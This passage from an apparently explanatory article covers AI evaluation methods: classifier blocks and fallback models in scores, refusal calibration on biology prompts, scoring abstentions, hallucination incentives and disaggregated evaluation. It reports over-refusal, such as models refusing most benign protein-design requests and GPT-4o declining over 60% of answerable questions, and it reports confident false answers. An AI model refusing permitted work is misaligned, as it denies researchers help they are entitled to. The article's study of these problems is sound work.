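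LatchBio also found that blocking depended on subject matter. The classifiers nearly always blocked work on how viruses or bacteria escape treatment, but they also blocked some analyses of human genomes with less obvious risk. They never blocked tasks about zebrafish or mice, and seldom blocked requests for help with statistical methods. They blocked every long task, which supports the concern that an average over unblocked tasks favours short ones. On a therapeutics benchmark, TxBench-PP, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio therefore chose not to quantify the difference in ability between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. It instead described individual tasks, such as one where only Fable 5.1 identified that samples from the same person at different times were not independent.

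Anthropic can also change the rate without changing the model. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it preferred many false alarms to delaying the release. On 7 August it announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The announcement mentions no change to Fable 5 itself. Virology, toxicology and molecular design queries still triggered the classifier, and the fallback model was now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. An evaluator who ran the same biology questions in June and again in late August could therefore have seen the blended score rise without any improvement in Fable 5, because Fable 5 answered more of the questions and Opus 5 answered the rest.

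Even a short system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, can change how often a model refuses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of biology requests, includes a small test of four alternative system prompts. Across these prompts, the refusal rates of three models from Amazon, Mistral and DeepSeek varied by 27 to 87 percentage points, while those of two Claude models varied by at most 7.

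### Why a bare refusal rate misranks models

A low refusal rate could mean that a model helps researchers or that it helps anyone with anything. To tell these apart, Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts in 47 matched sets of three. The prompts in each set involve the same kind of protein-design work and differ only in the target. In one set, the target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin under strict legal control in the dual-use version. The researchers gave each prompt to 19 models five times, and three other language models classified most of the answers.

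They then calculated Youden's $J$, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

$$J = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{dual-use}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{benign})$$

A model that refuses every prompt has a $J$ of 0, and so does one that refuses none. A value of 1 means that the model refuses all the dual-use prompts and answers all the benign ones. A few of the results show how little the overall rate reveals:

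| Model | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | Refused, all prompts | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

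Kimi K2.6 refused most often but hardly distinguished toxins from ordinary human proteins. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often and distinguished them best. The overall refusal rate rose by 16 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, and nearly all the additional refusals were of benign requests.

The change between Claude versions could have come from a stricter filter around Opus 4.7 rather than stricter training, since either would produce the same table. Of 2,223 refusals by Claude models, 2,218 received the same reason label, "safety policy", which Weidener and colleagues consider more typical of a few standard messages than of case-by-case judgement. They attribute the effect to the whole route by which a customer reaches the model, including any filters.

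$J$ depends on a disputable judgment about what a model should refuse. The dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose, so a model raises its $J$ by refusing people who may be developing a treatment. Weidener and colleagues also tried 15 prompts with an openly harmful purpose, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused these 96% of the time. Replacing the dual-use prompts with these raises its $J$ from 0.132 to 0.922. Gemini is therefore nearly ideal if one thinks it should help with legitimate work on dangerous proteins, and poorly calibrated otherwise.

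The refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Gemini gave partial answers with caveats to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, none of which count as refusals under the strict rate. The paper's methods section adds off-topic and cut-off answers to outright refusals, while its results section adds answers that deflect the request. GPT-5.4 Mini, a small model, has a dual-use refusal rate of 31.0% under the methods definition and 42.1% under the results definition.

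### Keeping blocks visible in the record

An evaluator can't choose between these ways of counting unless the harness records which requests were blocked. MemClaw (2026), a software vendor, ran a comparison in July in which judges gave 80 of Fable 5's answers marks out of ten. Four answers were blank, though the API had reported each request as successful. The judges gave the blanks about one point each, and Fable 5 came last in factual knowledge. MemClaw assumed the blanks were safety refusals and found that removing them would put Fable 5 first overall, at about 8.8. The blanks might have another cause, and removing them assumes that the model would have done as well on those four questions as on the rest. Even so, the original result was a poor measure of what the model knew.

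In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, a refused item typically scores zero by default, but an evaluator can have Inspect record the refusal as an error instead, according to the documentation page *Fallbacks*. The first such error stops the test unless the evaluator uses a separate setting to keep it running. If the evaluator switches on fallback, Inspect records which model produced each response and how many fallbacks each item involved.

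Fallback makes it harder to find the cause of a low score. Anthropic's API usually reports the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology, when it blocks a request without fallback, but omits it when a fallback model answers. An evaluator who wants both a usable score and the reasons for the blocks has to rerun the affected items with fallback switched off.

The fallback model may also keep responding after a single block. Inspect's documentation describes conversations in which later turns go straight to the fallback without a new classifier decision. A task counted as "fallback-assisted" may therefore be almost entirely the work of either model, and the only way to find out is to check which model produced each response.

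Fallback works only through Anthropic's own API. Inspect ignores the setting, with a warning, when it reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The documentation lists Opus 4.8 as the only fallback the API permits for Fable 5, but Anthropic's August announcement names Opus 5. Two evaluators who both report "Fable 5 with fallback" may have tested different pairs of models.

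Publishing both scores is becoming more common, at least for Claude. Vals AI (2026) published both for Opus 5 in July, when counting fallbacks as failures lowered its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 84.64% to 81.27%, and for Fable 5.1 in September. For Fable 5.1 it also gave the number of affected tasks on SRE Bench and Terminal-Bench, which makes the bounds possible. On its two legal benchmarks it gave only the pairs of scores, 55.29% and 54.33% on one and 6.67% and 5.83% on the other. The difference within each pair shows how many points depended on a fallback model but not how many tasks the classifiers interrupted, because an interrupted task that ends in failure scores zero under both counts.

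## Scoring abstentions and omitted answers

When a model leaves a question blank because it is unsure, the blank is evidence about what the model knows. A request blocked by a classifier is much weaker evidence, because the classifier reacts to the subject and doesn't check whether the model has the answer. The evaluator's method of marking blanks determines how much of this evidence the score reflects. Exam designers have studied for decades how to score questions that students skip.

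### Blanks in human exams

Guo and Xu (2019), in *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items*, distinguish *omitted* items, which a student leaves blank before going on to a later question, from *not-reached* items, which are blank at the end of the test because the student never got to them. Students usually fail to reach items because time runs out, so these blanks reflect their speed more than their knowledge. The same applies to an AI agent that exhausts its budget before the last items.

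An exam that gives zero for both a blank and a wrong answer encourages students to guess. The traditional remedy is the *correction for guessing*, which deducts a fraction of a point for each error. With $R$ right answers, $W$ wrong ones and $k$ options per question, the score is

$$R - \frac{W}{k-1}$$

On a five-option question, a blind guess gains one point one time in five and loses a quarter of a point otherwise, so it earns 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 on average. But a student who can rule out one option gains an average of 1/16 of a point by guessing. Two students with the same knowledge can therefore get different scores if one is more willing to guess.

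Whether an analyst can safely disregard blanks depends on why they are there. The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the standard classification in 1976. Here $r$ records which answers are missing, and $y$ stands for all the answers, including those that the test-taker would have given to the skipped questions:

| Kind of missing data | Condition | Example from an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | $P(r \mid y) = P(r)$ | A server fault loses one answer in twenty |
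| Missing at random | $P(r \mid y) = P(r \mid y_{\text{recorded}})$ | The harness ends the test after five recorded errors |
| Not missing at random | Neither equation holds | The model skips questions it would have got wrong |

In the first two cases, an analyst can usually estimate ability from the recorded answers alone, so statisticians call the missing data *ignorable*. In the last case, that estimate is biased.

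Suppose a student would get 70 out of 100 if she answered everything, but 20 of her answers are missing. If a fault lost them at random, about 14 of the 20 would have been right, which leaves 56 right out of 80. Ignoring the blanks gives the correct 70%, and marking them wrong gives 56%. If she instead skipped the 20 questions she was least sure of, and would have got only 5 of them right, she has 65 right out of 80. Ignoring the blanks then overstates her score at 81%, and marking them wrong understates it at 65%.

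Omitted answers can also distort estimates of item difficulty. If the students who skip a question are mostly those who would have failed it, the remaining answers make the question look easier than it is.

### Modelling the decision to answer

In 1983 Frederic Lord proposed that a test measures both the ability it is meant to measure and a "temperament" that affects whether a person answers. Later researchers turned this into a joint statistical model. A simplified form of Guo and Xu's version has three parts.

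The first is the usual IRT curve, in which the chance that test-taker $m$ gets item $i$ right rises with ability $\theta_m$. The second is a similar curve for the chance that the test-taker answers the item at all. Let $r_{mi} = 1$ now mean that there is an answer:

$$P(r_{mi} = 1) = \sigma(\tau_m - d_i)$$

Here $\tau_m$ is the person's tendency to respond, and $d_i$ is higher for items that people often skip. The third part is the correlation $\rho$ between $\theta$ and $\tau$ across test-takers. The analyst fits all the parts together, using both the pattern of blanks and the right and wrong answers.

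The correlation $\rho$ between ability and the tendency to respond determines how a blank affects the ability estimate. If both traits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, someone with tendency $\tau$ has an expected ability of $\rho\tau$ before their answers are considered. With $\rho = 0.8$, a person one standard deviation below average in responding has an expected ability of −0.8. With $\rho = 0$, the same person has an expected ability of 0, and the blanks make no difference. The data therefore determine how much a blank changes the estimate, whereas a marking rule applies the same penalty to everyone.

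Guo and Xu add a term that makes a blank more likely after earlier blanks, to capture running out of time. They also allow a blank to be less likely when the person would have answered correctly. This second term makes the missing data non-ignorable even if $\rho$ is zero. In simulations with 500 test-takers, their method recovered the true values better than *listwise deletion*, which discards every record with a blank and is a weak baseline when many answers are missing.

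The method infers what a blank means from the whole group of test-takers. If most people who skip questions are weak, it will underestimate someone who is strong but cautious, at least until that person's answers outweigh the group pattern.

### An entrance exam

Bacci and Bartolucci (2018), in *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, let the link between ability and skipping differ from item to item. They replaced the second curve with

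$$P(r_{mi} = 1) = \sigma(\gamma_{1i}\theta_m + \gamma_{2i}\tau_m - \delta_i)$$

If $\gamma_{1i}$ is zero, ability has no direct effect on whether people answer item $i$. If it is positive, more able people answer the item more often, given the same general tendency to respond.

They fitted this to a 2011 entrance test for an Italian economics faculty, taken by 1,217 students. The test had 13 questions on logic, 13 on mathematics and 10 on verbal comprehension, and the model included a separate ability for each subject. Wrong answers scored lower than blanks, so students had a reason to skip questions. On average, they left 38.5% of the mathematics answers blank, compared with 14.6% in logic and 8.9% in verbal comprehension.

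Removing the effect of ability on skipping made the model fit clearly worse. But the effect was statistically significant for only 14 of the 36 items, of which 10 were in mathematics, three in logic and one in verbal comprehension. Bacci and Bartolucci conclude that penalising a blank on those 14 items is reasonable, because a blank indicates low ability. On the other items the effect was weak (a sample of this size could miss small effects), so a penalty would mostly punish caution. Sex, type of school and final school mark all predicted ability, but none clearly predicted the tendency to respond.

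Ignoring the blanks would have changed the results for many students. The analysis sorted students into three ability classes, chosen to match the decisions to admit, admit with reservations or reject. The joint model put 28.0% of students in the top class, while a model fitted only to the recorded answers put 18.9% there and made the middle class larger by about the same amount.

### How penalties change a ranking of models

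AI evaluators commonly use both of the shortcuts that distort exam results. Most benchmarks mark "I don't know" as a failure. Statistical tools for benchmark results, such as the one in Qu, Heng and colleagues' (2026) *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, fit only the recorded cells of the results table. That is suitable when cells are empty because nobody ran the model on those items, but it would inflate the estimated ability of a cautious model if the evaluator entered its abstentions as empty cells.

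Suppose model A answers all of a benchmark's 100 questions and gets 50 right. Model B answers 60, gets 48 right and abstains on 40. The ranking depends on how many points an error costs:

| Points off per error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 50 | 48 |
| 1 | 0 | 36 |
| 3 | −100 | 12 |
| 9 | −400 | −60 |

A scores slightly higher than B on plain accuracy, but B scores higher if the deduction for each wrong answer is more than 1/19 of a point. A gave 40 more answers than B and got only 2 more right, so its extra answers had a net success rate of 5%. A is the better choice only for someone who would want an answer with a 5% chance of being right. With a 9-point deduction per wrong answer, both models would score higher by leaving every question unanswered.

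The right deduction follows from how sure a model should be before it answers. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and an error costs $w$ points, the expected score is

$$p - w(1-p)$$

An abstention scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if $p > w/(1+w)$. To make a chosen confidence $t$ the break-even point, set $t = w/(1+w)$ and solve for $w$:

$$w = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a deduction of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. The correction for guessing on five-option questions applies the same rule with $t$ set to 20%, the success rate of a blind guess.

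### Does accuracy scoring teach models to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring models on accuracy alone is one reason they state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" makes its argument in two stages. The first concerns early training, in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper predicts that the resulting model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

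The second stage explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Under plain accuracy, "I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above 0, so abstaining is never the best policy. Developers who select models by their benchmark scores will tend to select models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but its marking scheme could still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a falsehood.

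"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that extra tests for hallucination are unlikely to help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. It proposes that each question in those benchmarks state the deduction for errors and a threshold $t$, the confidence above which the model should answer. (The paper gives a deduction of 2 points for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) An evaluator could then run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model's answers become fewer and more accurate as $t$ rises. If the model scored poorly, the run with $t = 0$, which tells it to make its best guess, would show how much of the shortfall came from caution.

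The mathematics of the second stage is hard to dispute, but the claim about causes also assumes that developers train or select models for these scores strongly enough to shape how they behave when unsure. Kalai and colleagues support this claim with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment that retrains a model under different scoring. Three of the four work at OpenAI, and a developer can choose to train a model to abstain, whatever the leaderboards reward. Models released under the same incentives also differ widely in how often they answer wrongly instead of abstaining, so the incentives can't be the whole explanation.

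The proposal also has practical limits, several of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Ideally, the deduction for an error would reflect the harm it does, which varies with the user and the task. A scheme with only "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" penalizes a minor error as much as a dangerous one. It also has no obvious category for a hedged answer, an answer that leaves out a doubtful detail, or a clarifying question.

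### A benchmark that deducts points

Artificial Analysis, the company that ranks models, built a test with a deduction of 1 point per error. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tools, and its instructions say to answer only if it is confident. Another language model sorts the replies into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstained ($a$), and the index is

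$$100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The company also publishes a *hallucination rate*, $i/(p+i+a)$, which is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly. Some of the figures below are published, and the others follow approximately from the two formulas:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
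| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

Only three of the 36 models at launch scored above zero. GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku but ranked below it because it also gave more than twice as many wrong ones. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model but came third on the index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26), according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. By September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, just ahead of Artificial Analysis' result for Fable 5.1, which includes answers from a fallback model.

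The index rose by about 38 points from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1, with 31 points coming from more correct answers and only 7 from fewer errors. This suggests that knowledge has improved more than the tendency to abstain instead of answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis has since revised the benchmark, so the two results may not be strictly comparable. The hallucination rate also rose, but this doesn't show that the newer model is more prone to guess, because the rate covers only the questions a model fails to get right. The newer model gets twice as many right, so the questions it misses are a different and probably harder set.

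MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%. It must decline nearly every question that it can't answer correctly, but the rate doesn't measure how many it can answer. The index has a related weakness, because a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 launch models. All of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions. The best models now score above 40, so abstaining on everything would no longer earn a high rank, but a score near zero could still come from either a model that abstains on every question or one whose errors cancel out its correct answers.

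### When an abstention isn't doubt

Deducting points for errors makes sense if a model abstains because it is unsure, but *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the prompt can also cause abstention. The researchers gave three models logic questions that had definite answers and asked whether a conclusion was true or false, then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option. With this option, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. When the third option was a random word such as "Cerulean", they chose it nearly as often. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options made little difference.

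The researchers then took the questions on which the models had abstained and removed the third option. The models got about 66% of them right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence of bias rather than inability. But guessing alone gives 50% on a true-or-false question. If the models either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they knew about 32% of the answers and guessed the rest. A model with a 66% chance of being right should answer if the penalty for an error is 1 point and abstain if it is 3, and the instructions didn't state a penalty. The experiment shows that abstentions can conceal a good deal of ability, but not that most of them were mistakes.

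When asked to explain their abstentions, the models described the question as objectively unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. In a logic puzzle, "Unknown" can be a claim that the premises don't determine the answer, and here that claim is false. Some of these apparent abstentions may therefore be ordinary reasoning errors, which would also help explain why multiple-choice questions on other subjects were hardly affected.

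### Unsure of the answer, or no answer to give

A model should abstain when it doesn't know the answer or when the question has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tests whether the same signal can detect both cases. Wagner gave five small models up to 300 questions each, half of them unanswerable, and sorted the results into correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and unanswerable questions.

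One signal was the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. The other came from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity just before it answers. Wagner scored each signal by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random case from one group above a random case from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

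Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well (0.64 to 0.84 across the models). It barely separated answerable from unanswerable questions (0.54 to 0.67), while the internal probe did so almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.99). Much of the probe's success was due to the wording of the questions, though, since a classifier given only that wording reached 0.87.

Wagner therefore repeated the test on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. The words alone now gave 0.59. The trained probes fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, and confidence was close to useless at 0.50 to 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.67 at best. So the models have some internal information about false premises that their confidence doesn't reflect, but much less than the first test suggested.

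This limits what a deduction for errors can achieve. Any direct answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, so a model should abstain at every threshold, but a model that is confident in its answer will still give one. Telling the models to check premises didn't solve the problem, because they challenged sound premises about as readily as false ones. Giving that instruction only when the probe raised a flag tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

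Wagner also tried separate thresholds for confidence and answerability. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method kept 75% of the correct answers while meeting set limits on both kinds of error, whereas a single confidence threshold kept 31%. One limit allowed a wrong-answer rate of up to 50%, so the result is better evidence for separating the two signals than for the system's reliability. The probes also require access to a model's internal activity, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

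There may be more than two signals. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses "abstention" for every refusal to answer, including refusals meant to prevent harm. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) searched two small models for the internal patterns that control abstention over unclear questions, missing knowledge and human values. It found that the three patterns overlap only partly, which gives some support for counting these abstentions separately.

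### Recognising flaws in a document

Abstention benchmarks tend to show that models answer too often. AbstentionBench, which covers many kinds of unanswerable question, showed that even strong reasoning models often answer when they should abstain, according to the summary in *EARS* (2026). A model could fail such a test for several reasons, including ignorance of the subject.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) designed RefusalBench to exclude that cause. It shares its name with an unrelated biology benchmark, but its "refusals" are abstentions in the sense used here. It tests whether a model notices that a document doesn't support an answer. They began with 100 questions that all the leading models in their study could answer from a supplied passage. Language models then introduced flaws into the question or the passage, such as a contradiction, a false premise or a missing fact. For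 example, one original passage says that the East India Company gained a foothold in India in 1611. The altered version also mentions the Dutch East India Company and asks about "the company", so the question has no single answer. A model that passed the original and fails the altered version has probably failed to notice or handle the flaw.

Each model had to either answer an item or give a code for the type of flaw in it. Some of the changes to the items were mild enough that the model should still have answered. On the flawed items, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, abstained with the right code 73.0% of the time. On a second set, which required working from several documents, Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%.

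GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the flaws that called for abstention, but it also declined over 60% of the questions it should have answered. When it abstained, it named the right flaw 54.1% of the time. Across all models, "missing information" was a catch-all label. In the single-document set, the models applied it to 82% of the cases where the passage had the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asked for a city's average income. A model's stated reason for abstaining is therefore poor evidence of the actual cause.

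Stated confidence was no more reliable. The models gave the highest possible confidence on more than 73% of items but were right on only 40% to 69%. An instruction to answer only above 90% confidence would do little to make a model abstain if it nearly always states high confidence. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning improved its accuracy on flawed items by less than one point. Larger models were not consistently better at spotting flaws, even in families where they were better at answering.

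Language models wrote and checked the artificial flaws, although a human reviewer accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-document set and 88.3% of a sample from the other set. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The paired design is still useful for diagnosis because an evaluator can apply it to any set of questions that a model already answers correctly.

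## Breaking results down by what the items demand

After setting aside the faulty items, blocked requests and abstentions, an evaluator still has wrong answers to explain. The usual next step is *disaggregated evaluation*, which means splitting the items into groups, called slices, and scoring each one separately. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark may have answered 95% of the short questions correctly but only 25% of the long ones, and that gap is a much better clue to why it failed than the average.

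*Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of face-analysis software by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made the method well known. It tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's system was right about 88% of the time overall, but it misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Another system, Face++, misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, so a breakdown by skin type alone would have hidden the difference between the women and the men.

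### Choosing the slices

Evaluators of language models often break results down by topic, because many benchmarks come with topic labels. They can also break them down by user group (such as the language or dialect of the question), by difficulty, or by the skill an item requires. A topic breakdown shows where a model is weak but not why, since a model can fail physics questions because it doesn't know the physics, gets the algebra wrong or misreads the question. Difficulty ratings are useful only if they don't come from the model's own results, because labeling the items it failed "hard" doesn't explain why it failed them. A breakdown by skill gets closest to a cause, but somebody has to judge which skills each item requires.

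Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, point out that disaggregated evaluation is a simple idea but involves many design choices. Some, such as how to sort people by skin type, affect the results and therefore the conclusions, while others directly affect people, including those whose data the evaluators use. Barocas and colleagues want evaluators to document these choices and the reasons for them, because readers can't interpret the results otherwise.

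That documentation should also record whether the evaluator chose the slices before or after seeing the results. Choosing them beforehand makes the analysis a test of a prediction. An evaluator who instead searches the results for a weak slice will nearly always find one. Searching is a good way to get ideas, but they then need testing on fresh items. A simple way to do this is to search one half of the benchmark and check the findings on the other half.

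### When the total disagrees with every slice

Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones. Model A answers all of them. A safety classifier blocks Model B on 80 of the hard items, and the evaluator leaves blocked items out of the score:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 90 of 100 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Hard items | 50 of 100 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Total | 140 of 200 (70%) | 88 of 120 (73%) |

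Model A scores 10 points higher than model B on both the easy items and the hard ones, yet B has the higher total. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because five in six of B's scored items are easy, compared with half of A's. Weighting the two slices equally for both models puts A ahead, 70% to 60%.

If two models answer the same items, a model that scores higher on every type of item also scores higher overall, because both totals weight the types identically. If each model leads on one type, the overall ranking depends on how much weight each type gets, so two benchmarks with the same types of item in different proportions can rank the models in opposite orders without either being wrong.

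### Small slices, and many of them

B's 40% on hard items comes from only 20 answers, so the 10-point difference there could easily be luck. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.4 points on 1,000 items, but 9.2 points on each slice if those items are split into 40 slices of 25. If a model had exactly a 70% chance of success on every item, the worst of its 40 slices would typically still score about 50%, and someone who found that slice by searching would probably make up an explanation for a result that was due to chance.

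Significance tests alone don't remove the problem. With 40 independent slices and the usual 5% threshold, an evaluator should expect two false findings, and the chance of at least one is 87%. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of slices, which gives 0.125% here. That threshold is strict enough to miss many real weaknesses in slices of 25 items, so fewer, larger slices usually work better.

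Exam designers ran into a further difficulty. A score on one part of a test can be a worse guide to a person's ability *on that part* than the score on the whole test. The statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a check for this in 2008. It compares how much of the variation in true subscores (the scores people would get on an endless supply of such items) each of the two observed scores can predict. For the observed subscore, the answer is its reliability:

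$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{true}}$ is the variance of the true subscores across test-takers and $V_{\text{error}}$ is the variance due to chance. For example, a test might have four topics of 25 items each, and the models' true scores on each topic might have a standard deviation of 14 points. If each subscore has a standard error of 9.2 points, its reliability is 196 / (196 + 84), or 0.70, which means it predicts 70% of the variation in the true topic score. If true scores on different topics correlate at 0.95, the total on all 100 items predicts 87% of that variation, so it is a better guide to the true topic score than the subscore is. If they correlate at 0.5, the total predicts only 53%, and the subscore is worth reporting. The two predict equally well when the correlation is about 0.73.

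Language models' scores on different topics are often highly correlated, as with the two halves of MMLU, so many topic breakdowns on leaderboards may fail Haberman's check unless each topic has hundreds of items. The check also depends on which models are compared. If the true scores of a few leading models have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the reliability of a 25-item subscore drops to 0.23. A weighted combination of the subscore and the total does at least as well as either alone, if there is enough data to set the weights.

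### Rating what each item demands

Even a large subset of results can mix different causes of failure. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. The makers of all four benchmarks present them as tests of mathematical reasoning. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the differences by rating what the items require. OlymMATH Hard requires much more reasoning than OlymMATH Easy and about the same amount of everything else. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but a lot of scientific knowledge, which is enough to make the model's scores on the two similar.

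Their method, which they first published as a preprint in 2025, rates every item on 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover other things that make items harder:

- *Atypicality* is how unusual the item is. A model may pass a very typical item because it saw something similar in training.
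- *Volume* is how much work the item bundles together. If a model gets 95% of simple sums right, it will get ten in a row right only 60% of the time, though no single sum has become harder. (Much of the Tower of Hanoi dispute was about this.)

There is also a separate rating, from 0 to 100, for how hard the answer is to guess.

Each scale has a written rubric with levels from 0 (the item doesn't need the ability) to 5 and above, and three example items for each level. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could solve an item one level higher. This is meant to make level 4 on one scale comparable with level 4 on another, but Zhou and colleagues haven't calibrated the levels against human results. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for jobs and defines the levels only within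 each capability.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To measure a model's ability on a scale, Zhou and colleagues take the items at each level of that scale, leave out any item with a higher demand on another scale, and plot the share that the model passed. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve and define the model's ability as the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%.

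Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an estimated ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, based on items of which it passed 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items to the test would lower its average score to below 40%, but it would still pass the same share of items at each level of difficulty, so its estimated ability would still be 4.3. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because the percentage depends on the height of the bar.

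A model's profile under this method doesn't change when other models join the comparison, unlike latent dimensions estimated from results alone. But the procedure removes only items with a *higher* demand elsewhere, so an item at level 4 for science may also be at level 4 for logical reasoning, and failing it can count against both abilities. Few items reach level 5, and the fit includes an artificial point that sets success to zero at level 20 and carries half of the total weight. Estimates of ability above 5 therefore depend partly on that assumption. The strongest of the 15 models in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and newer models will need harder items.

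### Explaining one failed item

A logic question gives four premises (all A are B, some B are C, no C are D, all D are E) and asks how A relates to E. The right answer is that nothing follows. Suppose a model answers that some A are not E.

Zhou and colleagues use a nearly identical question as an illustration, and suggest that it may be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for modelling other minds. If it rates no higher than 1 on anything else, and the model's profile shows an ability of 2.6 in logical reasoning and at least 3 on every other scale, then the model falls short only in logical reasoning, so that is the proposed explanation.

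An evaluator should test the explanation on new items before paying for more training. If it is right, the model should fail most items that demand level-4 logic and little else, and pass most items of the same kind at level 2. If the model passes the level-4 items, the explanation is wrong and the evaluator should go back to the answer key and the transcript.

The same failure would mean much less for a stronger model. A model with an ability of 4.3 should fail nearly half of the items at level 4, so one failure there is unremarkable, and the profile can't show why the model failed that item and not a similar one. The profile also treats every failure as a lack of ability, so refusals to answer hard chemistry questions would look like missing knowledge. Zhou and colleagues removed about 27% of their original items because of doubtful answers, ambiguity or disagreement between graders, which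 deals with many faults in the test but not with a model's unwillingness to answer.

### How well the ratings hold up

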